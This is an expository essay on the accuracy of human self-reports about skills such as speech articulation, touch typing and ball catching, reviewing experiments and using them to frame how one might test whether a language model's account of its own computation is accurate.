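# How accurately people describe their own skills, and what this implies for judging AI introspection

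## What an accurate report about one's own skill would be

A self-report is a statement that a person or a machine makes about its own states, methods or reasons. When the report is about a skill, other people can often check it. For example, a fluent English speaker easily makes the first sound of "sip" many times a day, but if asked where the tip of the tongue goes, the speaker may have to try it before answering, and may still be wrong. A sensor on the tongue can check the answer. If someone asks a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how it added 48 and 27, it will probably reply that it added the ones, carried the one and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The network may or may not have computed the sum that way, and researchers can investigate this by examining the numbers inside it.

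Both cases involve a competent performance, a description of it, and an independent measurement, the ground truth, for scoring the description. The questions are how accurately people describe their own skills and what that implies for testing whether a language model's description of itself matches its computation. The human record matters because we may be tempted to judge a machine's self-knowledge by the human standard. If people describe their skills badly, a model that does the same is not unusual, but that doesn't make its descriptions any more trustworthy.

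Introspection here means a self-report that is accurate because it draws on the state or process it describes. A correct answer alone doesn't show introspection, since a speaker who once read a phonetics textbook could answer the question about the tongue without drawing on anything in their own mouth.

### Kinds of knowledge behind a skill

Psychologists distinguish procedural knowledge, the know-how people show by performing a task, from declarative knowledge, which they can state. The best-known evidence comes from H.M., a patient who could no longer retain new facts after brain surgery but still got better with practice at tracing a shape seen in a mirror. Many researchers concluded that skills and facts depend on separate memory systems.

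Implicit knowledge is knowledge that guides behaviour but that its possessor cannot report. It only partly overlaps with procedural knowledge. A cyclist can report some of what cycling involves, such as leaning into a turn, and some implicit knowledge has little to do with skill. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) points out that amnesic patients show the effects of earlier experience when they complete fragments of words, or when they judge an unknown name to be famous because they have come across it before. Partly for this reason, many psychologists came to prefer "implicit" to "procedural".

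In philosophy the distinction goes back to Gilbert Ryle, who separated "knowing how" from "knowing that" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle argued against the idea that a person acts intelligently by first consulting a truth and then applying it. Consulting a truth can itself be done well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting a further truth, nobody could ever begin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, the main reply comes from philosophers who hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They argue that people can use what they know without contemplating it. For example, someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically, but still acts on the knowledge that turning it opens the door.

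The dispute is still open, but neither side needs to hold that skilled people can say what they know. In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, Stanley and Krakauer (2013) argue that skill requires factual knowledge, but they deny that this knowledge has to be verbal. On their account, practice improves both the precision of a movement, which may need no knowledge of facts, and the choice of the right action, which does. An athlete may know what to do to start an action without being able to put it into words.

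The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave this inability its usual name, tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave cycling and swimming as his first examples. A cyclist relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole, and so knows those acts only through their result. Polanyi allowed that motion studies could identify some of them afterwards. He also observed that a person may swim with an entirely wrong idea of how he or she keeps afloat. This second observation matters more for self-report, because swimming does nothing to correct the wrong idea, and the swimmer can hold it for as long as he or she can swim.

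### Outcome, method and mechanism

A question about a skill can be about the outcome, the method or cues the person used, or the underlying mechanism. These are different levels of report, and accuracy at one implies nothing about accuracy at another. In a tennis serve, the outcome includes where the ball landed and how fast it went. The method and cues are what the player did or watched for, such as how high the toss was, when the knees bent, and whether the opponent's position decided the target. The mechanism is what produced the result, including the rotation of particular joints, the firing of muscles and the activity of the brain.

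Elliott and colleagues (1995), in *Contributions of upper limb segment rotations during the power serve in tennis*, used three cameras running at about 200 frames a second to film the serves of eleven high-performance players, then calculated how much each rotation of the arm added to the speed of the racket. At impact the racket head was moving at 31 metres per second on average. Internal rotation of the upper arm, a twist about its long axis, contributed the most to that speed, at 54.2%. Flexion of the hand at the wrist contributed 31.0%.

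The players had mastered this twist, but they may not have been able to name it. In the coaching article *Internal Shoulder Rotation*, a player recalls being shocked by the research and concludes that most players, and even most coaches, had not understood where the speed came from. This is an anecdote, but it fits what studies of players' knowledge have asked about. *Mental representation and motor imagery training* divides the serve into three phases with eleven parts, including the ball throw, the bending of the knees, the acceleration of the racket and the follow-through. The list does not include rotation of the upper arm, so a player could put all eleven parts in perfect order without mentioning the largest source of racket speed.

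Players do much better at the level of method. *Group Differences and Similarities in Mental Representation Structure of Tennis Serve* reports that experienced tennis players grouped the parts of the serve in a way that closely matched its functional structure. Badminton players, whose sport has a similar overhead stroke, produced the same grouping. The result is therefore good evidence of organised knowledge about overhead strokes, but weak evidence that the tennis players drew on anything only they could know about their own serves.

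The levels apply to a language model too. "The answer is 75" reports an outcome, "I carried the one" reports a method, and a statement about which parts of the network combined the digits would report a mechanism. The border between method and mechanism is not sharp. For example, a player who has studied biomechanics may deliberately practise rotating the upper arm, which makes the rotation part of their method. In a test, the question, the answer and the ground truth should all concern the same level.

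### What people can report, and when

The most influential theory of when self-reports are accurate comes from *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). It uses a common model of memory, in which short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to. Short-term memory has room for only a few familiar items, perhaps four. Some of what it holds passes into long-term memory, and the person may or may not retrieve it later. Reports can draw only on these two kinds of memory, so people can report what they attended to but not steps that never entered short-term memory.

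An adult who adds 3 and 4 retrieves the answer directly. The numbers, the instruction to add and the result may all pass through short-term memory, but no intermediate steps do, so the person has almost nothing to report about how they did it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head, by contrast, has to hold the carried 3, the partial product 315 and finally 765, and could name each of them. Ericsson and Simon estimated that the shortest steps people can report last a second or two. Recognising a face or a word may take a tenth of a second or less, and people can report only the result.

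Practice can make a reportable process unreportable. Ericsson and Simon compared this to compiling a computer program. The process runs perhaps ten times faster, but its intermediate results are no longer available to report. One of their examples is a 1935 experiment in which people solved a long series of anagrams that all scrambled the letters in the same simple way. The participants came to rely on the pattern without reporting it. When the scrambling was more complex, and the solution presumably took deliberate work, people did notice the pattern. A beginner may therefore be able to describe steps that an expert can't.

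The accuracy of a report also depends on when the person makes it. Someone who thinks aloud during a task voices what is in short-term memory at that moment. Ericsson and Simon predicted that this would slow the work a little without changing its course, as long as nobody asked for explanations. A report made just after a short task can still draw on fresh memory traces, but one made after a long session has to rely on long-term memory. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" makes an accurate report even less likely, because the person may remember a general procedure, generalise from a few remembered trials, or redo one of the tasks and watch what happens. The person may also describe how one ought to do such tasks, and nothing in the answer distinguishes this from a memory.

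The wording of the question can create the same difficulty. If an experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything. Without such a memory, it is much harder to mention unprompted that one was first trying to get X. In another study that Ericsson and Simon discuss, a boy playing a wheel of fortune had learned to anticipate from patterns whether he would win. When asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he did not know. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the actual patterns.

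People can report very accurately on what they are attending to. In one card-sorting experiment, participants stated a rule before placing each card, and they followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon contrasted results like this with a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who had argued that people often cannot say what influenced their responses and offer plausible theories instead. Ericsson and Simon did not dispute the errors, but replied that many of the questions were asked too late or were about something that was never in memory, such as how a person would have behaved under different conditions.

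The reply is persuasive, but predicting what someone can report requires knowing what they attended to, and often the report is the only evidence of that. Ericsson and Simon conceded that the studies in the 1977 review gave little information about what participants attended to and that they could only speculate. The theory is strongest where the task limits the possibilities, as in mental multiplication, where nobody reaches 765 without some intermediate result.

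### Two criteria for judging a failed report

Shanks and St. John argued that when a person performs well but describes the performance badly, we can infer that the knowledge is implicit only if two criteria are met. The information criterion requires that the experimenter ask about the knowledge that actually controls the behaviour. The sensitivity criterion requires that the questions be good enough to bring out whatever the person consciously knows.

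They illustrated both with an experiment that Pawel Lewicki and colleagues published in 1987. A target appeared in one of four quadrants of a screen, and participants pressed a matching button as fast as they could. The trials came in sets of seven, and the target's positions on the first, third, fourth and sixth trials together determined its position on the seventh. Participants became faster over 4,608 of these seventh trials and slowed down again when the experimenters changed the rule, so they had learned something about the sequence. None of them could state any of the rules, or even pick out which earlier trials mattered.

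The study has trouble meeting the information criterion because participants didn't need the full rule to speed up. If the target was in the first quadrant on the sixth trial, it was twice as likely to appear next in two particular quadrants as in the other two. A participant who had learned only this regularity would have responded faster but still counted as unaware, because the experimenters accepted only a complete sequence of positions.

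The sensitivity criterion raises a different problem, because people showed their knowledge at the screen, with the quadrants in view and their fingers on the buttons, and then had to describe it without these cues. Free recall is a demanding test, and earlier memory research had shown that recognition tests pick up items it misses, but not the reverse. An experimenter can meet the criterion by showing that the questions draw out everything the person knows, which is very hard, or by making the test of awareness as similar as possible to the task.

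Shanks and St. John used these criteria to argue against the claim that people learn unconsciously, but they accepted that people often perform better than they can explain. The criteria limit what one may conclude from a bad description, though they don't make the description any better. A participant who leaves out a rule may have known part of it, or may have needed a better question. When a participant confidently states a false rule, the error is harder to explain away, although the false rule may overlap with the true one enough to produce most of the right responses.

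### How a language model computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer transforms the list using numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they depend on the input. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. One trip through the layers is called a forward pass. A model that answers "75" without writing out any working may do all the addition in a single pass.

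Most current language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets the computation for a new token draw on activations from earlier tokens. When a model explains how it reached 75, it can therefore still use traces of the computation that produced that answer. If each pass began with only the text, the model could only reread the question and answer, as any outsider could. In the standard design, however, each layer can draw only on what earlier tokens had computed by that same depth, so a result that first appeared near the top of the stack is available only to the last few layers. The model also can't read its own weights and has access only to some of what they produced.

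This makes accurate self-report possible in principle but does not show that it occurs. To describe its own addition, a network would have to learn to pick out the relevant traces and turn them into true sentences about the method, and ordinary training does little to teach this. In the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in mostly human-written text, where people explain addition by talking about carrying the one. In later stages, developers reward answers that human or automated graders prefer. A grader that sees only the text cannot distinguish a true account of the computation from a fluent account of the schoolbook method, and will tend to reward both.

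A model can thus produce a convincing human-style explanation whether or not it has any access to its own workings. It is like the person in Ericsson and Simon's account who answers from general knowledge of how a task should be done, except that the model has absorbed far more of that knowledge than any person could. The explanation might even be correct, if the network happens to add the way schools teach. One check is to ask an outsider the same question, such as a second model that sees only the sum and the answer. If the outsider's explanation is just as accurate, the first model's accuracy is no evidence that it used information about its own activations.

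## Asking speakers where their tongue is

Speech is a convenient skill for testing how well people can describe what they do, because most adults have practised it since infancy and instruments can record the tongue's position at any moment. The questions are usually about method, meaning where the speaker puts the tongue, and not about the muscles and nerves that move it.

### The articulatory awareness task

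In *Toward an index of oral somatosensory acuity*, Gritsyk, Kabakoff and colleagues (2021) tried out a test, which later studies call the articulatory awareness task, on 20 female college students. The speaker hears a sound and a word that contains it, such as "ee" as in "heat", and says the sound three times. In the first block of questions, the sound is a consonant, and the speaker says whether it came from the front of the tongue, as "t" does, or the back, as "k" does. In the other three blocks, the speaker alternates between two vowels, such as "oo" and "ee", three times, then says which one had the tongue further back, higher or lower, depending on the block. Every question has two possible answers, so someone who guessed throughout would get about 50% right.

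These conditions are good for self-report by Ericsson and Simon's standards. Speakers answer right after making the sound, and once they know what the questions are about, they can attend to their tongue while making it.

In *Auditory and Somatosensory Development for Speech in Later Childhood*, Ayala, Eads and colleagues (2023) put 34 of these questions to 98 children aged 9 to 15. The median score was 73.5%, or 25 correct answers. Someone guessing would score that high less than once in 200 attempts, so the children clearly knew something about their tongues. But a child who reached that score by knowing some answers and guessing the rest would have known slightly under half of the answers.

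Adults did no better than children. In *Sensory acuity and cross-language phonetic similarity jointly predict second language vowel production*, Li, McAllister and colleagues (2026) gave the task to 40 English-speaking adults who were learning Mandarin and had no training in phonetics. Their mean score was 72.5%, and individual scores ranged from 41%, which is no better than guessing, to 94%. Neither study was designed to compare children with adults, but the adults' extra years of talking seem to have taught them little about where their tongues go.

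Younger children find such questions harder. In *Tactile awareness in children and adults during the production of isolated syllables*, Lohman and colleagues (2001) tested 90 people in three groups, with average ages of 6.8, 10.7 and 18.8 years. Each person imitated a syllable and described where the tongue had been, then answered multiple-choice questions about its height, how far forward it was, and whether it had touched the teeth or anything else. They had a line drawing of the mouth to help them answer. Scores rose with age. Ayala and colleagues found a weaker trend in the same direction, which was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Older children may sense the tongue better, but they may also be better at reading a diagram or concentrating on a dull task.

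The wording of the questions also matters. Children need the same knowledge to answer "Which vowel is higher?" and "Which vowel is lower?", yet their scores on these two blocks correlated only moderately (0.43). Guessing accounts for some of the disagreement because each block had so few questions. Even so, a wrong answer to one version is weak evidence that the child lacked the knowledge, which is the concern behind the sensitivity criterion.

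### Why vowels are harder than consonants

The children in Ayala and colleagues' study had a median score of 77.8% for consonants and 75% for each of the two blocks on vowel height. On the block asking which vowel was further back, the median was 55.6%, or five questions out of nine, about what they would get by guessing. Scores on this block varied a lot, so some children may have known most of the answers while others may have confused front with back.

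Touch probably explains part of the difference. To say "t", a speaker presses the tip of the tongue against the ridge behind the upper teeth, and to say "k", the speaker raises the back of the tongue to the soft palate. Both contacts are easy to feel. During a vowel, the tongue has to leave a passage open for the air. *Tongue-palate contact during selected vowels in children with speech sound disorders* (2014) reports that none of the typically developing children in the study made complete contact across the palate during any vowel. The tongue may still touch at the sides, but the speaker feels less contact and must rely more on proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement.

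Touch can't be the whole explanation, because the children judged the height of vowels almost as well as they judged consonants. The jaw may have helped them. English speakers generally open the jaw wider for a low vowel, such as the one in "hod", than for a high one, such as the one in "heed". They can feel the jaw drop and could see it in a mirror, but a tongue moving backwards gives them no such clue. A child could therefore have inferred the tongue's height from the jaw, without sensing the tongue at all, and scored the same as a child who did sense it.

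Even professional training leaves large gaps in people's knowledge of tongue placement. Kocjančič Antolík's *Ultrasound Tongue Imaging in Second Language Learning* describes a study of 175 Australian speech and language therapists, who need this knowledge for their work. For 18 of 24 speech sounds, fewer than 12% of them correctly described where the tongue touches the palate. They were generally right about the midline of the palate but wrong about its sides. Describing a whole pattern of contact is much harder than choosing between front and back, because there are many ways to get it wrong. A person may know that "t" involves the front of the tongue without ever noticing that the sides of the tongue also press against the palate.

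### What the answer key can hide

Ayala and colleagues scored the children's answers about vowels against typical acoustic positions. The vocal tract's resonant frequencies, called formants, change with its shape. The first formant tends to fall as the tongue rises, and the second tends to fall as the tongue moves back, so a chart of the two shows roughly where the tongue is. The researchers used such charts for regional dialects of American English, and avoided pairs of vowels whose areas on the chart overlapped. This gives a reasonable answer key for a typical speaker, but it could be wrong for a particular child, since nobody looked inside the children's mouths.

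A key like this could be wrong about English "r", which speakers make in different ways. Some curl the tip of the tongue upwards, others keep the tip low and bunch the body of the tongue towards the palate, and many do something in between. Listeners usually can't hear the difference. If the key allowed only one tongue shape, it would mark some speakers wrong for describing their own tongues correctly, and give credit to others who described the standard shape but used another. Lohman and colleagues tested "r", and it was one of only two consonants on which the age groups did not differ significantly. Accepting only one tongue shape could produce that result, although "r" may just be hard to feel at any age.

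For vowels, the answer key is probably least reliable on the question the children found hardest. The second formant falls both when the tongue moves back and when the lips are rounded, so someone who says "oo" with tightly rounded lips and the tongue fairly far forward can sound much like someone whose tongue is further back. Some of the answers counted as errors may therefore have been accurate, and the true level of awareness could be higher than 55.6%. It could also be lower, if some children gave the expected answer when their tongue was somewhere else.

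The task also can't test for privileged access, because the correct answers are the same for every speaker. A listener asked about a child's tongue could say the sounds, notice where their own tongue goes, and perhaps get the same score as the child. Comparing speakers with outside observers would be informative only if the answers differed between speakers and the researchers knew what each speaker's tongue had done.

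It is technically possible to check speakers' reports about their tongue against its measured position. In *Somatosensory categorization of vowels*, researchers tracked each participant's tongue with electromagnetic articulography, which uses small sensors glued to the tongue. Participants followed a visual guide to move the tongue into various postures, whispered while white noise masked their hearing, and then named the vowel that matched the posture. Naming a vowel is easier than describing a position, but the answers can be compared with the position of that person's own tongue.

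### Using the position of the tongue without describing it

Speakers also use information about the tongue to control their speech, which they can do without describing anything. Researchers can test this with a bite block, an object held between the teeth that fixes the jaw, so the speaker has to move the tongue differently to produce the usual sound. McFarland and Baum (1995) tested 15 French speakers immediately after inserting a block and again 15 minutes later. The speakers compensated well, but not immediately, and small differences from their normal speech remained.

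Speakers in an ordinary bite-block test can correct themselves by ear, so Ayala and colleagues played masking noise to the children and had them speak very quietly. The children held a tongue depressor between their front teeth, which put the jaw in the wrong position for each vowel. They held it upright for "heed" and "who'd", which kept the jaw 1.75 centimetres open, and flat for "had" and "hod", which kept the jaw nearly closed. The researchers measured how far each child's formants shifted from their values without the depressor. A smaller shift meant the child had compensated better, presumably by feeling where the tongue was.

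Children who compensated better tended to score slightly higher on the awareness task. The rank correlation was −0.28, which is negative because a smaller acoustic error is better. It accounts for about 8% of the variation in the children's rankings. The real link could be stronger, since imprecise measurements weaken a correlation, or weaker, since children who concentrate well may do better at both tasks. According to Ayala and colleagues, the earlier study by Gritsyk and colleagues found no significant correlation among adults, but it was small enough to have missed one.

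Speakers can also correct their tongue position when something pushes the tongue off course. In *Quick speech motor correction in the absence of auditory feedback*, a robotic device pulled speakers' tongues forward while they were producing a French vowel. They partly compensated even though they could not hear themselves, with the third formant recovering but not the first or second. Making this correction does not require being able to say which way the tongue moved.

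People have much more trouble when they have to move the tongue deliberately. Ouni (2014), in *Tongue control and its implication in pronunciation training*, asked about two dozen French speakers to make twelve simple movements with the body of the tongue, such as pushing it forwards or pulling it backwards. The experimenter showed each direction by hand, and an ultrasound probe under the chin recorded the tongue's movements. Two judges scored the recordings on a ten-point scale. The average was 5.77, and nobody performed all twelve movements correctly. When a movement started from a familiar French sound, the speakers produced the sound very accurately but then often moved the tongue the wrong way.

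Fourteen of the participants then spent 15 to 20 minutes practising while they watched their own tongues on the ultrasound screen. Their average rose from 5.72 to 6.34, while participants who had taken a break instead did not improve. Ouni cautioned that seeing the tongue may not explain all of the improvement, because the other group was not told to practise. The experiment tested whether people can follow instructions, and someone might know where their tongue is but be unable to move it on request. However, participants who watched the screen said they had not known they made these French sounds this way.

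Speakers may even misjudge the outcome, how well a sound came out. In *From Awareness to Articulation*, Seppälä, Tamminen and Railo (2026) had Finnish speakers pronounce an unfamiliar Estonian vowel and rate their confidence after each attempt. Both pronunciation and confidence improved during the experiment, but confidence did not predict which attempts were accurate. These results are preliminary and cover 13 of a planned 80 participants, so a modest relationship could still emerge.

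Awareness of the tongue may still be useful when a sound is new. Li and colleagues recorded their 40 learners saying two Mandarin vowels, one that resembles English "oo" and one that English lacks, which is roughly an "ee" with rounded lips. Learners who scored higher on the awareness task pronounced the new vowel more like native speakers, but their awareness scores did not predict accuracy on the familiar-sounding one. This fits the idea that people need to think about where the tongue goes only when they have no habit to rely on. However, Mandarin lessons may have taught some of the learners about tongue positions, which would have improved both their awareness scores and their pronunciation.

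Li and colleagues also tested implicit control by having learners place the tongue midway between its positions for the vowels in "had" and "hod" twenty times under masking noise. Neither accuracy nor consistency on this task predicted how well they pronounced either Mandarin vowel. In Gritsyk and colleagues' smaller study, by contrast, progress in learning Mandarin vowels was related to the bite-block test but not to the awareness task, and participants who showed a weaker sense of the tongue on the bite-block test tended to improve more. That study trained people on vowels that were new to them, while the learners in Li and colleagues' 2026 study had been studying Mandarin for between four months and twelve years. Li and colleagues suggest that implicit control may matter more at the start of learning, but with samples this small, the disagreement could also be due to chance.

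Speakers therefore have only partial and uneven access to what their tongues are doing. They can usually tell whether the front or the back of the tongue is touching something, and many can tell a high vowel from a low one, perhaps using cues from the jaw. Most perform near chance when judging which of two vowels is further back, even though they put the tongue in the right place for both whenever they talk.

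## Asking typists and ball catchers what they do

The tongue is hard to see, so researchers sometimes have to work out its position from the sound. A typist's answer is easier to check, because the letter D is in the same place on every standard English keyboard and anyone can look. A ball catcher's account is harder to check than a typist's, but a camera can record where the ball went and where the catcher's eyes were.

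### What typists know about the keyboard

Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, tested how well typists knew the standard layout. According to Vanderbilt University, where several of the researchers worked, 100 people took a short typing test and then had 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a blank keyboard. On average they typed 72 words a minute, about six keystrokes a second, with 94% accuracy, but they put only about 15 of the 26 letters in the right place on the blank keyboard.

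The typists misplaced some letters as well as leaving some out. The Dish's *Keyboard Consciousness* (2013), a blog post that quotes a press account of the experiment, says they misplaced 22.3% of all the letters. If that is right, more than a quarter of the letters they wrote down were wrong. Some of these may have been guesses, since a wrong letter scored no worse than a blank key.

The blank keyboard test was hard because it allowed only about three seconds per letter, and one misplaced letter could take another letter's space. When Snyder and colleagues asked about one key at a time, accuracy rose to 79%. The blank keyboard test had therefore missed much of what the typists knew, so it did not meet the sensitivity criterion. But the typists still did worse than when they typed, and they also showed gaps and errors in their knowledge on a recognition test.

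Skilled typists judge the positions of keys more accurately after typing the letters than when they only imagine the keyboard. Liu, Crump and Logan (2010), in *Do you know where your fingers have been?*, asked typists to judge the direction from one letter to another on the keyboard. One group imagined the keyboard, another could look at it, and a third typed the two letters before answering. The group that imagined the keyboard made larger errors in the angle and took longer than either of the other groups. In a second experiment, typists placed one key relative to another, and those who relied on imagination again did worst, on both angle and distance.

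The typists who typed the letters first made the movement and then described what they had felt or seen, like the English speaker who has to say "sip" to find out where the tongue goes. Their answers were more accurate, but they could have learned much of what they reported by typing, without having known the layout beforehand. Someone watching their fingers might have done about as well.

### Whether typists ever knew the layout

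Many psychologists would explain these results by saying that the typists once knew the layout but lost the ability to report it as they practiced, as Ericsson and Simon's comparison with compiling a program implies. If this is right, people who have just learned a keyboard should know its layout better than people who have used one for years.

Snyder and colleagues tested this by teaching 24 skilled typists the Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places. Once the typists were reasonably proficient, they filled in a blank Dvorak keyboard and placed about 17 letters correctly. The researchers found no difference between their knowledge of the two layouts, although they had spent about two hours with Dvorak and about 12 years with the standard keyboard. Gordon Logan, the psychologist who supervised the study, concluded that people don't consciously learn the layout in the first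 place.

This is stronger than the result requires. Seventeen letters is well over half the alphabet, so the learners had learned many of the locations well enough to state them. They had not learned the whole layout and then forgotten it, unless they forgot it within two hours. They were also unusual beginners, because they could already type and were following a touch-typing course. Logan recalled that when he was a boy, typing classes began by making pupils memorise the keyboard. People who learned that way might be able to report much more at the start, and perhaps for years afterwards.

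### The two-loop theory of typing

In 2011, Logan and Crump proposed that typing involves two nested control loops. The outer loop turns ideas into sentences and words, or takes them from a page, and passes the words to the inner loop. The inner loop puts each word's letters in order and produces the keystrokes. A skilled typist only has to intend the word "dog", and the three keystrokes follow in about half a second.

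One account explains how the inner loop could choose keys without using facts about the keyboard's layout, such as "D is in the middle row". The loop combines the goal, "type DOG", with the keys already struck, and compares this combination with others in memory. The closest match supplies the next key, which at the start is D. Striking D changes the combination, so the closest match now supplies O, and the cycle continues until the word is finished.

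The theory explains why typists describe the keyboard badly. They answer questions using the outer loop, which handles the words but has no information about how the inner loop produces the keystrokes. A keystroke also takes only about a sixth of a second, which is too short to report according to Ericsson and Simon's estimate, while the typist may keep the word in mind for longer.

Liu, Crump and Logan had already used a two-level model to interpret their findings, so typists' poor answers are not an independent test of the theory. Typing speed provides better evidence. People start real words sooner, and type them faster, than made-up strings with the usual English letter pairs, as we would expect if the outer loop passes on whole words. Knowledge of where the keys are seems to be organised in smaller units. When a box covers their hands and the keyboard, typists make about as many errors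 on real words as on the English-like strings, but more on random strings, which suggests that they rely on practice with particular letters or pairs of letters.

If so, the blank keyboard test may not meet the information criterion, because it measures knowledge of the whole layout, which typists may not use. A typist who can get from T to H and from H to E can type "the" without knowing where those letters are on the keyboard as a whole. Typists' failure on the test shows that they can't state the layout, but not that a complete layout is unconsciously guiding their fingers. They also make many more errors when the box hides the keyboard, so their 94% accuracy depends partly on seeing it.

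### How people catch a ball

Catching provides a better test of implicit knowledge because researchers have a precise and well-supported theory of the information people use. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, looked at balls thrown directly towards a catcher, who has to decide whether to stand still, run forward or run back. The useful cue is the angle of gaze, meaning how far above the horizontal the catcher has to look to keep watching the ball. It can change in three ways during the flight:

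| Where the ball is heading | What the angle of gaze does | What a catcher who is running forward should do |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the catcher | Rises, then falls | Speed up |
| Towards the catcher's eyes | Rises throughout, but more and more slowly | Carry on |
| Over the catcher's head | Rises faster and faster | Slow down |

A catcher running backwards should do the opposite, speeding up if the angle rises faster and faster and slowing down if it starts to fall. The rule is therefore to run so that the angle of gaze keeps rising at a decreasing rate. Catchers can't use it to work out where the ball will land. They keep adjusting their speed, and if they can run fast enough, they reach the right place at the same time as the ball.

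The middle row of the table surprises most people because the catcher's gaze keeps rising while the ball falls. To see why the gaze rises, suppose there is no air resistance and a ball thrown from eye level takes *T* seconds to reach the catcher's eyes. After *t* seconds, its height above eye level is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal distance from the catcher is *v*(*T* − *t*), where *v* is its horizontal speed. The tangent of the angle of gaze is the height divided by the distance. The (*T* − *t*) cancels, leaving *gt*/(2*v*), which grows at a constant rate until the ball arrives.

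When the tangent grows at a constant rate, the angle rises more and more slowly. For a ball thrown at 45 degrees, the angle of gaze is about 14 degrees a quarter of the way through the flight, 27 degrees halfway, 37 degrees at three quarters, and almost 45 degrees at the end. The angle keeps rising as the ball passes its highest point, halfway through the flight. Air resistance changes these figures, but the angle still rises throughout the flight, more and more slowly.

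### What catchers say they do

Reed and colleagues first asked 18people, all of whom considered themselves above average at ball games, to imagine catching a ball thrown from 20 metres away. The participants had to say how they would know whether they were in the right place or had to move. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics graduate student trying to work out the answer from first principles. He said he had not thought of it before, and his theory of how people use the angle was wrong.

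Some of the others attributed their skill to "experience" but could not say what experience had taught them. The rest said that they used the highest point of the ball's flight. They thought they were in the right place if it was halfway between them and the thrower, and had to run forward if it was closer to the thrower. This can't be how they do it, because fielders start running in the correct direction before the ball reaches its highest point, and someone facing the ball can't tell when it gets there. Air resistance also makes the flight lopsided, so the highest point would be a poor guide to where the ball lands. The participants seem to have pictured the throw from the side, as a spectator would see it.

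People might still know how their gaze moves without realising that it matters. In a second experiment, Reed and colleagues therefore explained the angle of gaze to 24 students, using the examples of watching a rocket go up and a parachutist come down. The students imagined someone gently throwing them a ball from eight metres away. They described how the angle would change if the ball landed short, if they caught it at knee level, if they caught it in front of their eyes, if they had to reach up for it, and if it flew over their heads. They also rated their confidence from 0 (a pure guess) to 10 (certain).

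The students' accuracy ranged from 98% for the trajectory they described best to 28% for the ball caught at eye level, which is the one catchers try to bring about when they run. Most students said their gaze would go up and then down. They were about equally confident about all five balls. People who played for their university or region described the eye-level catch no more accurately than the others. The three judges who marked the descriptions agreed only weakly (0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but inconsistent marking is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 percentage points.

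Even the accurate answers may not have come from introspection. Someone who assumes that the gaze follows the ball up and down will be right about a ball that lands short. The same person can work out that they would be looking straight up at a ball passing overhead, and be right again. The assumption fails only for a ball that arrives at eye level. Reed and colleagues suggest that the students used this assumption for every trajectory, which would also explain why they were equally confident about all of them. If so, the students could score 98% on one question without any access to what guides their catching, and only their answers to the harder question showed this.

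### Asking straight after a catch

The third experiment made the questions easier to answer. Nine students chose from seven descriptions of how the angle of gaze might change, including the correct one, "up at a decreasing rate". They first did this for imagined balls. Then they tried to catch 20 real throws while concentrating on their gaze, and chose a description after each one. A camera recorded the ball and the catcher's eyes from the side, so the researchers could compare each answer with how that person's gaze had moved on that throw.

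For balls caught in front of the face, the average score was 0.44 out of 1 before the catches and 0.53 just after them. The average in the second experiment had been 0.28, and neither the rise from 0.28 to 0.44 nor the rise from 0.44 to 0.53 was statistically significant. Choosing from a list just after a catch seemed to produce better answers than describing an imagined catch, although the difference was borderline significant (p = .051). Reed and colleagues acknowledged that the emphasis on sensitive questions was somewhat justified.

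For each person, the researchers also looked at the catch closest to eye level. The recordings show the angle of gaze rising throughout, but only one of the nine people chose the correct description. Six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said it had gone up and then dropped sharply at the last moment.

Some of these errors are more serious than others. By the end of the flight the angle is rising slowly, so "constant" is nearly right, and the rise may have been too slight to notice. Reed and colleagues reply that catchers in earlier work used this cue to control their running at even steeper angles, so their visual system must detect it. That is good evidence about how people control their movement, but people may not notice everything their visual system detects. The two people who reported a sharp drop were much more clearly wrong, because their gaze had been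 going up. They seem to have trusted the idea that the eyes must come down with the ball over what they had just experienced.

Skilled players were more confident in their answers about imagined balls. Mean confidence was 5.35 for people who rarely or never played ball games, 6.27 for average players and 7.70 for skilled ones. Mean accuracy for the same groups was 0.775, 0.700 and 0.750. Only two of the nine participants were skilled, and the analysis treated each person's five judgements as independent, so it may exaggerate the effect. Still, these results give no reason to prefer a more skilled player's answer about how a catcher's gaze moves.

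### The sceptics' case

Some psychologists, including Shanks and St. John, doubt that such experiments show implicit knowledge. In 1997, Pierre Perruchet and Jorge Gallego went further and denied that the mind contains implicit representations. They held that the representations people build from what they perceive are conscious.

Sceptics have often found a simpler explanation for an apparent case of learning without awareness. Reed and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which people balanced on a platform and moved it to follow a target. One 25-second stretch of the target's path kept recurring, and people improved on it, apparently without noticing the repetition. Perruchet and two colleagues showed that the path contained other regularities that people could more plausibly have learned. The participants may have been unaware of the repeated stretch because they never learned the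 stretch itself. In some experiments on learning sequences, people got faster only towards the end of short runs that they could also recall or recognise, which suggests that performance and awareness go together.

The same might be true of catching: people might control, and be aware of, something that merely varies along with the angle of gaze. Reed and colleagues reply that theirs is the only theory of how people catch balls that come straight at them, and that it accounts for 99% of the variance in the data. They add that any alternative cue would have to be so closely tied to the angle of gaze that someone aware of the cue could easily work out what the angle was doing. Their second argument is weaker, because people often fail to draw simple conclusions from things they know, especially about a quantity that an experimenter has only just explained to them.

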